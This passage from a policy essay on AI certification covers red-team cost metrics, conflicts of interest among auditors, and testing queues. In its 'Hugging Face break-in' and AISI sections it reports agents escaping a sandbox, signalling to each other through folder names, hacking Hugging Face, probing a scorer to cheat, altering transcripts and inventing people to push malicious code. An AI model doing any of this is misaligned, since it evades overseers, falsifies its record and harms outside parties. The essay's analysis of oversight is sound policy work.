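If the pass rule were "no successful attack", all of those systems would fail. It would be more useful to measure how much effort an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably making four leading models assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack tried, and FAR.AI found no general method for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper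 to break.

The cost of developing an attack gives some information about hostile users, which a failure rate on ordinary prompts cannot. An authority could require, for example, that an attack cost at least $50,000 to develop. However, only the first attacker bears that cost. Once they publish the method, others can copy it for almost nothing, so a certificate based on this cost could quickly become worthless.

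A more basic objection is that red-teaming is too loosely defined to certify anything. One team might spend an afternoon typing rude questions into a chatbot, while another spends three months attacking it with special software and full access. Both could truthfully report that external red-team testing had found no serious problems. The problem extends to AI testing generally, since *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) notes that practitioners have not agreed on what makes a good evaluation.

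This objection is strong against a certificate that records only that red-teaming took place. It is weaker if the certificate specifies the dangers the testers looked for, the access and time they had, and the result that would have counted as a failure. Red-teaming could then provide evidence of faults, while a large set of independent trials estimated how often ordinary failures occur. A buyer would also need to know whether the testers had a financial interest in the result.

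### The Hugging Face break-in

Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could break into computer systems, with the usual safeguards reduced to reveal their full abilities. The models worked as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory.

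OpenAI described how the agents got out in a technical report published in August. On July 8, the agents began using folder names in the package store to leave each other messages. By the next day, one had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. The agents then looked for information about their test on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Between July 11 and July 13, they used exposed credentials and newly found flaws to run code on Hugging Face's live systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

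OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly received tasks that were impossible because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be used in that way, and these agents started looking for ways to cheat.

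When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it said the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The models had already worked out how to produce the hidden data that would prove success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, there was no such check, so the models could have passed impossible tasks by cheating. Anyone relying on the scores would then have credited them with break-ins they never achieved.

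The agents also tampered with the evidence by making it look as though they had run a different command. METR found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's findings have limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. METR has since argued that investigators should be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

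OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the cyber test, but they decided it did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI took the package store offline after agents had gained control of it, made some repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The agents began planning their next escape a day later.

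Government testers have had similar trouble. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in late July in which the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

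AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to make the test realistic, so they did not have to escape. It had no live monitoring of the runs, and a general security alert exposed the activity three days after it started. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and added live monitoring and tighter internet controls. By October 1, it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

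These incidents create a difficult choice for testers. A sealed simulation protects the public but may hide how an agent would treat real people, while a realistic test can reveal that behaviour but exposes people to it. The safest approach is probably to simulate the outside world in more detail, including fictional maintainers and websites, and to allow real internet access only when a live monitor can stop the agent. Marcus's process would also need rules for the testers' security, because it would send them the most dangerous systems.

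### Risks before delivery

The research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Under Marcus's process, the institute rates a deliverable when its producer is ready to hand it over, so it would have had no reason to rate this prototype. Even a perfect test at delivery would have come after the attack, if it happened at all.

The American order has the same gap, because its 30 days of early access are tied to a release. The EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Yet a company can use an unreleased model for months to write code or run experiments, often with more access and fewer safeguards than a customer would get.

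The dangerous behaviour can also begin during training. OpenAI found that its training may have accidentally rewarded some of the conduct behind the attack. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, said that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

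Marcus could have covered some of this by treating internal use as a delivery. The laboratory's research team would be the producer, and the staff who test the model or use it for their work would be the consumer. The model would then need a rating before it received powerful tools or access to company systems. This would be too burdensome for every experiment, but it could apply to models that pass a capability threshold.

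An external test before internal use would still require running the model somewhere. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. An institute would therefore need to inspect the sandbox, the monitoring and the emergency procedures before the first risky run. It could ask a company to show that an unexpected internet connection stops the test automatically. At OpenAI in June, the staff on call had to decide whether to stop the test, and they let it continue.

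## Who accredits, assigns and pays the testers

Marcus wanted testers to be independent of AI vendors, but he did not specify who would choose or pay them. Without a rule, the vendor would probably do both, because it needs the certificate.

Suppose the maker of the triage assistant asks two testing firms for a quote. The first would have doctors judge 3,000 patient messages and would report every serious error. The second would use 300 messages, charges much less and has never failed a product. The maker wants to sell to the clinic, so it has a good reason to hire the second firm. The first firm can guess why it lost the job and may test less strictly next time, so standards can fall without anybody offering a bribe.

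Accreditation, the usual remedy, can keep out incompetent firms, but accredited firms still have to win customers. The best evidence on how much the need to win customers matters comes from Indian factories, where certified auditors had been reporting on pollution for more than a decade.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced compulsory audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state pollution board. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no report risked closure.

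Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different incentives would make the auditors more honest. Working with the board, they studied 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

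1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
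4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

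Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just inside the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

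The new rules cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. At plants under these rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the changed incentives, and not only from attracting more honest firms.

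Actual pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contributed to the gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

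The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The board's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

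Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They could not separate the effects of its four parts, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the people checking them. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that.

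### What carries over to AI

Many of Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they were officially certified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their licences. Testers could easily do the same if Marcus's institute accredited them and let producers choose among them.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. Producers could pay a fee into a pool run by the institute, which would set a price for testing each type of product. The price would have to cover all the work involved, including doctors' time when the product is a triage assistant. Otherwise testers would have a reason to cut corners, no matter who paid them.

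Random assignment is harder for AI products than for textile plants because AI products differ more from one another. The institute would have to draw from testers who know the field, and there may be only two or three. A tester may also need weeks to understand a complicated system. For similar cases, such as a financial auditor learning a company's books, Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year. A long assignment could make the tester too friendly with the producer, but the producer could not end it after a bad report.

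Repeat checks are the hardest part to transfer. Two teams measuring sulphur dioxide in the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two red teams attacking the same chatbot may find different faults because one had a lucky idea. A missed fault therefore does not prove dishonesty. Repeat checks would work better for large sets of ordinary trials, where a second team could run a new sample of patient messages, or regrade the saved answers, and compare the failure rates. If the institute rechecked a random 20% of reports, a tester who falsified ten of them would have an 89% chance of having at least one of the ten rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

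To check red-teamers, the institute could secretly plant a known fault in a copy of the product and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues cited theoretical work on a similar arrangement, in which an employer changes something at random to find out whether a worker reports the change. A team that misses several easy planted faults should probably get less work, though finding them doesn't prove that a team can find unfamiliar ones.

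The institute could also look for test results that cluster just inside the permitted limit, the pattern that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. For example, if a certificate allowed one serious error per 1,000 uses, the institute could examine more closely the reports of any tester that kept finding rates just below that.

Honest test reports must also have consequences for producers. The stricter version of Marcus's process would impose them for high-risk products, but the producer of a low-risk product has much less to lose from a failed test.

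### Voluntary certificates and the wrong applicants

There is a reasonable case for letting low-risk producers ask for a certificate. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that AI has become what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so discount every seller's claims. In such a market, a company that spends heavily on safety can't charge more for its product. Publishing its own test results may hurt it, because a competitor that admits no weaknesses looks better.

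Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. An independent certificate could help such investors assess those risks.

But a certificate is informative only if good products are more likely to have one than bad products. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, wrote this condition as

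P(certificate | trustworthy) > P(certificate | untrustworthy),

and then showed that a well-known certificate did not meet it.

Edelman studied TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, two organisations that awarded seals for websites to display. He compared their members with other popular websites, using safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software visited sites, signed up for their emails and installed their downloads to detect junk mail and spyware.

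| Group of websites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The result also held among just the sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

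TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. It charged members up to $7,999 a year, so turning a site away cost it money. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. The share of untrustworthy members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour. He suggested that reputable early members had given the seal a good name, which worse sites could then exploit.

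BBBOnLine examined applicants more carefully and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. However, it had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its better result could also be due to chance, because it is based on three bad sites when the average rate would give about seven.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If applicants are much worse than average, rejecting 12% of them may still leave a group that is worse than average.

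A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's seal covered privacy, so a site could keep it while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that most users would agree with SiteAdvisor when the two disagreed, and disclosed that he was on its advisory board. He was probably right about the users, who took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour. An AI certificate could mislead people in the same way. If testers had checked a recipe chatbot only for offensive language, a parent might still take its certificate to mean that it handles allergies safely.

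The same selection problem could affect Marcus's low-risk producers. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 recipe chatbots, 100 give dangerous answers. Their makers have more trouble finding customers, so half of them apply for a certificate, compared with a fifth of the makers of the 900 good chatbots. A lenient test passes 95% of the good applicants and 60% of the bad ones, so 171 good chatbots and 30 bad ones get certificates. About 15% of the certified chatbots are dangerous, compared with about 9% of the uncertified ones, so a supermarket that wants a safe chatbot would do better to choose one without a certificate.

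If a stricter test passed only 10% of the bad applicants, about 3% of the certified chatbots would be dangerous. With these application rates, the certificate is a good sign only if the test fails more than 62% of the bad applicants.

The institute could make the voluntary route safer by assigning the tester and recording each request before testing starts. It could then publish failures and withdrawals as well as passes, so a producer could not quietly try one tester after another. Compulsory testing avoids this selection problem because every high-risk producer has to apply, but a tester chosen by the producer would still have a reason to be lenient.

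### Four current designs

Of these designs, only Illinois's is already law. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

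Under the Illinois rules, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. The auditor must have worked with experts in frontier model safety, but the audit provisions do not set up a body to accredit auditors or require developers to rotate them, and in that respect they are weaker than the old rules in Gujarat.

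The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Officials would therefore struggle to check the auditor's work. Still, the lead auditor has to sign the report, and a well-known firm might be reluctant to risk its reputation.

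The Illinois audit also differs from the testing Marcus proposed. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the law's other requirements. The auditor doesn't have to test a model before release, and a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI. Their four AI Assurance Levels show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, roughly the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on information from the company. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at more of the organisation. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level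 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

These levels measure the strength of the evidence, while Marcus's tiers measure the danger of the product. A certificate could show both, so the clinic would know whether the testers had examined the triage assistant themselves or mostly read the producer's documents. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major update.

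They are less definite about payment, and only recommend exploring alternatives to having the developer pay. They do want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the firms and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting reforms of 2002. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI, so they know the work well but might also gain from more testing.

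ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the August 2026 blueprint, has the strongest protection against lenient testers. It covers five risk domains: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and AI that acts outside human control. Responsibility for checking whether developers follow their safety frameworks would shift in three phases:

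1. Government examiners do all the checks.
2. In each risk domain, the government and one accredited private verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine each domain. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

A domain moves to the next phase only when officials certify that enough accredited verifiers exist, which may never happen. The government does some of the examinations in every phase. It also has sole authority to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough and to grant or withdraw accreditation.

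Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer, rotate verifiers, and investigate when two of them reach markedly different conclusions. The second verifier would therefore provide a repeat check on every examination instead of a fifth of them.

In the last phase, both verifiers could still have a reason to be lenient, because the one the government assigns this year may hope that the same developer will choose it next year. If both were lenient, their reports would agree and trigger no investigation. The government's own examinations might expose this if it did enough of them. The government could remove the incentive more directly by assigning both verifiers.

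The Federation of American Scientists proposes a system in which developers would not pay the assessors. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to provide an outside check on the NSA's ratings under Executive Order 14409. These centres do long-term research for federal agencies. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

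These centres would have little reason to please an AI company, but they might want to please the government. They depend on federal contracts and already work for some of the agencies whose judgements they would check. If the NSA wanted a particular model above the threshold, a centre that disagreed would be contradicting an important customer. Publishing at least a summary of such disagreements would help.

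| Design | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who supervises | Who can remove the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The pollution board, with little checking | The plant, by hiring another; the board, by decertifying it |
| Gujarat, new rules | Duflo and colleagues, at random | A central pool | The researchers and the board, using repeat checks | The board |
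| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | No dedicated body | The developer, by hiring another |
| Brundage and colleagues | Not settled, with limits on shopping for auditors | Probably the developer, until an alternative exists | A non-profit auditor of auditors | The same body |
| ARI, final phase | The developer picks one, the government the other | Developers, through a regulator's fund | The government | The government |
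| Federation of American Scientists | The Defense Department | The federal government | Federal agencies | Presumably the Defense Department |

ARI's design looks the most promising of the four because it separates payment from the developer and includes a second opinion. It is also closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, though nobody has tried it on AI companies.

All four designs are for frontier developers or their models, so none would provide a tester for the triage assistant. A health regulator could adapt the Gujarat rules for medical AI. Makers would pay a set fee into a pool, the regulator would draw an accredited tester at random from those with clinical staff, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests. A maker could object to a tester that also worked for a competitor, but the rules would need to limit objections so that it couldn't keep rejecting testers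 until it got the one it wanted.

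## Delay and testing capacity

An honest, competent tester is little help to a producer who has to wait a year for one. Under the stricter version of Marcus's process, a high-risk deliverable can't reach its consumer until it has passed, so a month in the queue delays delivery as much as a month of testing. The length of the queue depends heavily on the tiers. If the institute lowers the threshold for a high-risk rating, more products go to the same testers and every product waits longer.

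### How the queue grows

Suppose the testers can complete *m* tests a month and *a* products arrive for testing each month. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a product's arrival to its result is

*W* = 1 / (*m* − *a*) months.

The table shows what happens when the testers can complete ten tests a month.

| Arrivals per month | Capacity in use | Average time to a result | Products waiting or in testing |
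|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a month | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 months | 99 |

In every row, the test itself takes about three days on average, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Products arrive irregularly, and some tests take longer than others. Testers can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one, so when they have little spare capacity, each backlog takes a long time to clear.

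Lowering the bar for testing slightly can therefore make the wait much longer. Suppose the institute rates 100 deliverables a month and sends eight to testing. If it lowers the bar so that an average of 9.5 qualify, each waits four times as long. If more than ten qualify, the queue keeps growing until the institute raises the bar or finds more testers. Harmless products that raters wrongly send to testing also take up places.

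Marcus's repair loop adds to the testers' work because products that fail come back for retesting. If eight new products arrive each month and one test in five leads to another, the testers must run 8 / (1 − 0.2) = 10 tests a month. That uses all their capacity, so the queue never reaches a stable length.

The formula assumes that products arrive at random, test times vary widely, one team tests everything in order of arrival, and no producer gives up. Waits could be longer in practice if specialists in coding agents sat idle while triage assistants waited for doctors to test them. More uniform test times would shorten the wait before a test, halving it if every test took the same time. But short waits require spare capacity, which can look wasteful. A budget officer who saw testers idle for a fifth of the month might cut capacity from ten tests a month to nine. With eight products arriving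 each month, that would double the average time to a result.

### When a test is worth the wait

A long queue also changes which products are worth testing. A simple rule is to test a product when

*p* × *H* × *d* > *c* + *k* × *W*,

where

- *p* is the probability that the untested product will fail seriously;
- *H* is the harm from that failure, in dollars;
- *d* is the share of such failures that testers would catch and the producer would fix;
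- *c* is the cost of the test;
- *k* is the cost of each month's delay, including what users lose by not having the product.

Suppose the triage assistant has a 2% chance of a failure that would cost $50 million, and testing would prevent 60% of such failures. The test is then worth 0.02 × $50 million × 0.6 = $600,000. If the test costs $150,000 and each month of delay costs $400,000, the total cost is $550,000 with a one-month wait and $950,000 with a two-month wait. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about five weeks.

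The rule ignores the cost of the delay each product causes the others. Suppose every product has the same figures and the institute goes from eight tests a month to nine. The ninth product waits a month, which costs $400,000. The other eight each wait an extra half month, which costs another $1.6 million in total. The ninth test is worth $600,000 but adds $2 million in delay costs. On these figures, the institute would do best to test only seven products a month, even though a ninth test satisfies the rule.

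Adding testers is usually better than skipping tests. When nine systems arrive a month, raising capacity from ten tests a month to eleven halves the average time a system takes to get through testing and cuts the cost of delay by $1.8 million a month. If the extra capacity costs about as much as one test, $150,000 a month, the saving is about twelve times the cost.

These calculations assume that every month of delay causes the same loss and that somebody can estimate *p*. They leave out the possibility that producers build safer products because they expect a test. Because the producer bears much of the loss from delay and patients bear much of the harm from unsafe products, a producer that considered only its own losses would probably choose too little testing.

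The rule becomes unreliable when a failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a model could cause $1 trillion in harm and testing would again prevent 60% of failures. If the probability of failure is one in a million, the test is worth $600,000 and justifies a wait of five weeks. If it is one in 10,000, the test is worth $60 million and justifies a wait of more than 12 years. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the answer depends on a guess. An irreversible disaster also doesn't average out over many products the way ordinary losses do. For the few models that might cause one, it makes more sense to always require testing and reserve enough testers to do it quickly.

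### Review times for medical devices

The American system for medical devices is the most developed example of sorting products by risk before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides devices into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, can go on sale without an application, much like direct delivery. Most Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need a 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective. New kinds of device that don't seem to need the strictest review can use a route called De Novo.

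| Route | Applications, 2025 | Staff hours per review, 2025 | Average days to a decision, 2024 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMA | 90 | 2,077 | 320 |
| De Novo | 69 | 717 | 248 |
| 510(k) | 4,151 | 104 | 144 |

The figures for applications and staff hours come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, which covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The times come from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and cover applications from the previous fiscal year, because FDA has decided nearly all of those. The PMA average excludes a few cases that went to an outside panel.

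The tiers save reviewers a lot of work. A PMA review takes one person about a year, 20 times as long as a 510(k) review. At these averages, the applications in the table need about 670,000 staff hours. Giving all of them a full PMA review would take about 9 million hours, 13 times as many.

The tiers save much less calendar time. One person could do 104 hours of work in under three weeks, yet the average 510(k) took 144 days. FDA spent about 69 of those days waiting for the company to answer questions or supply more data. The average 510(k) also went through 1.69 rounds of review, and repeated rounds can add considerable time even in a system that has run for decades.

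FDA has missed targets for total time. For 510(k)s from fiscal 2024, the official average, which FDA calculates slightly differently, was 139 days against a goal of 124. PMA applications from 2023 averaged 302 days against a goal of 290. FDA blamed the PMA result partly on the pandemic, when reviewers gave priority to COVID-19 products and other applications waited. A safety institute could face the same problem if an emergency involving one model took its best testers away from other work.

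In the first half of 2026, the average time was about 599 days for a PMA and 156 for a 510(k), according to an analysts' count in the trade publication MedTech Dive. These figures look worse than those in the table, but a few very slow cases raised the PMA average. The two sets also aren't directly comparable, because the analysts counted devices that FDA cleared or approved during those months, however long ago they were submitted.

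### Two queues for cryptographic modules

Another NIST programme, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, is a closer match for the arrangement Marcus wanted. It validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that products use to encrypt data. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data have to use validated modules. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, but a government office has to review their work before a module gets its certificate.

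NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the steps for validating a module. A laboratory tests the module and recommends it for validation. NIST collects a fee for many submissions, checks the submission quickly, and then queues the module "pending resource availability". Reviewers later read the documents and send comments to the laboratory, which may have to run more tests. After a final check, NIST issues the certificate.

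A cryptographic module can spend far longer waiting for review than under review. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that tracks security certificates, covers an Amazon module that had entered the list of modules in process by May 2025. It waited 329 days for a reviewer, and the review and comments then took 48 days. This is only one case, but long delays were widespread. According to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by the consultancy Corsec, only 19 modules had completed the process by February 2024 under the current standard, which NIST had begun applying in 2022.

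NIST responded that month by offering interim certificates for modules that had arrived before 2024. These certificates last only two years, and *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, notes that they give less assurance because reviewers examine the modules less rigorously. Lawlor (2025), from another testing laboratory, judged in slides from that autumn that the measure had not shortened waits much. He counted 236 modules at the government stage and 243 more in laboratories, and estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme. The programme had issued seven validations in August and most of September, and at that pace it would have taken about five years to clear the government's list.

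The pace has improved since then. According to Lawlor, NIST planned to give some simpler modules a more focused review. The government's list had 244 modules on July 24, 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 217 on August 10, by sec-certs' count. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 183 on November 23. Of the 174 modules on the November list whose details are public, only 12 were waiting for a review to start, and eight of those had been waiting less than four weeks.

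Another 65 of the 174 were with the laboratories, which had to answer comments or resubmit documents. More government reviewers would not speed up that work. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19, 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, NIST was still checking answers to its comments.

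In Marcus's process, accrediting more testers may only move the queue from the laboratories to the institute. If laboratories can finish 30 tests a month but the institute can review only ten reports, producers will get ten certificates a month. The institute could avoid this by letting accredited testers issue certificates themselves and checking a random sample afterwards, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

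### Too few assessors in Europe

The European Union lets notified bodies certify medical devices, so no central office can delay the certificates. It still ran short of assessors after a stricter device law took effect in 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had sent the notified bodies 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal for an extension. The EU then moved the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for the rest.

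Without the extension, hospitals could have lost devices they had used safely for years. But it also let devices stay on sale for longer without meeting the stricter rules. When a government can't test everything by a deadline, it often postpones the rules or weakens the tests, as NIST did with its interim certificates. A large high-risk tier could therefore protect consumers less than a smaller one that testers can handle.

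### What the safety institutes could handle

Reich thinks he was about the fifth employee of the American institute, and its staff was still small when he left. Sexton puts the budget of its successor, CAISI, at about $15 million. At FDA's average payroll cost of about $222,000 per person, that would pay for about 67 people, with nothing left for computers or outside experts. FDA spent $683 million on its device programme in fiscal 2025, about 45 times CAISI's budget.

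Britain's AISI is larger, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It has tested more than 30 frontier models since November 2023, roughly one a month. That may be enough for a handful of leading developers, provided they don't all release models at the same time. The proposed $100 million a year for CAISI would probably give it similar capacity.

Neither institute could come close to handling every deliverable. OpenAI said in January 2024 that users had created more than 3 million custom GPTs in two months, all of which Marcus's process would cover. If an official needed ten minutes to rate each one, the ratings alone would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 240 people. If only one in 1,000 were high-risk, testers would have 3,000 products to examine. If each product took the 104 hours FDA needs for its quickest main route, the testing would take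 about 150 people another year.

Most custom GPTs have few users and can do little harm, so an institute could exempt them from testing unless they performed a task on a short list, such as giving medical advice. Software could do much of the initial sorting. Officials would still have to decide which products to leave untested, because no plausible budget would cover them all.

### Ways to shorten the wait

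Fees are the simplest way to pay for more testers. FDA collected $420 million in device fees in fiscal 2025, about 60% of what the programme spent. Part of the fee money depends on performance. FDA had met its target for giving companies early written advice, so it could collect more and raise its hiring goal for the year from 24 people to 83.

Charging fees doesn't always lead to more staff, however. FDA made 79 of the 83 hires and blamed a government-wide hiring freeze for the shortfall. NIST also charges fees for cryptographic modules, but Lawlor described a growing programme with shrinking resources. An institute that charges for tests needs the legal power to spend the money on testers, and permission to hire them even when the rest of the government can't hire.

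Automation could also raise capacity. NIST says cryptographic modules are now too numerous and complex for the staff available at companies, laboratories and the validation office. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which laboratories submit test evidence in a standard format through a direct connection between computers. This should reduce incomplete submissions and help reviewers find what they need faster. The team has so far demonstrated the system only in a laboratory environment, so its effect on real waiting times is unknown.

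An AI tester could go further by running thousands of trials overnight, but the time saved depends on how much of the work it can take over. If a test of the triage assistant takes five weeks, and doctors spend four of them judging difficult cases, automating everything else can save at most one week. Current models may also be able to judge many of those cases, though the institute would first have to compare their judgements with the doctors'.

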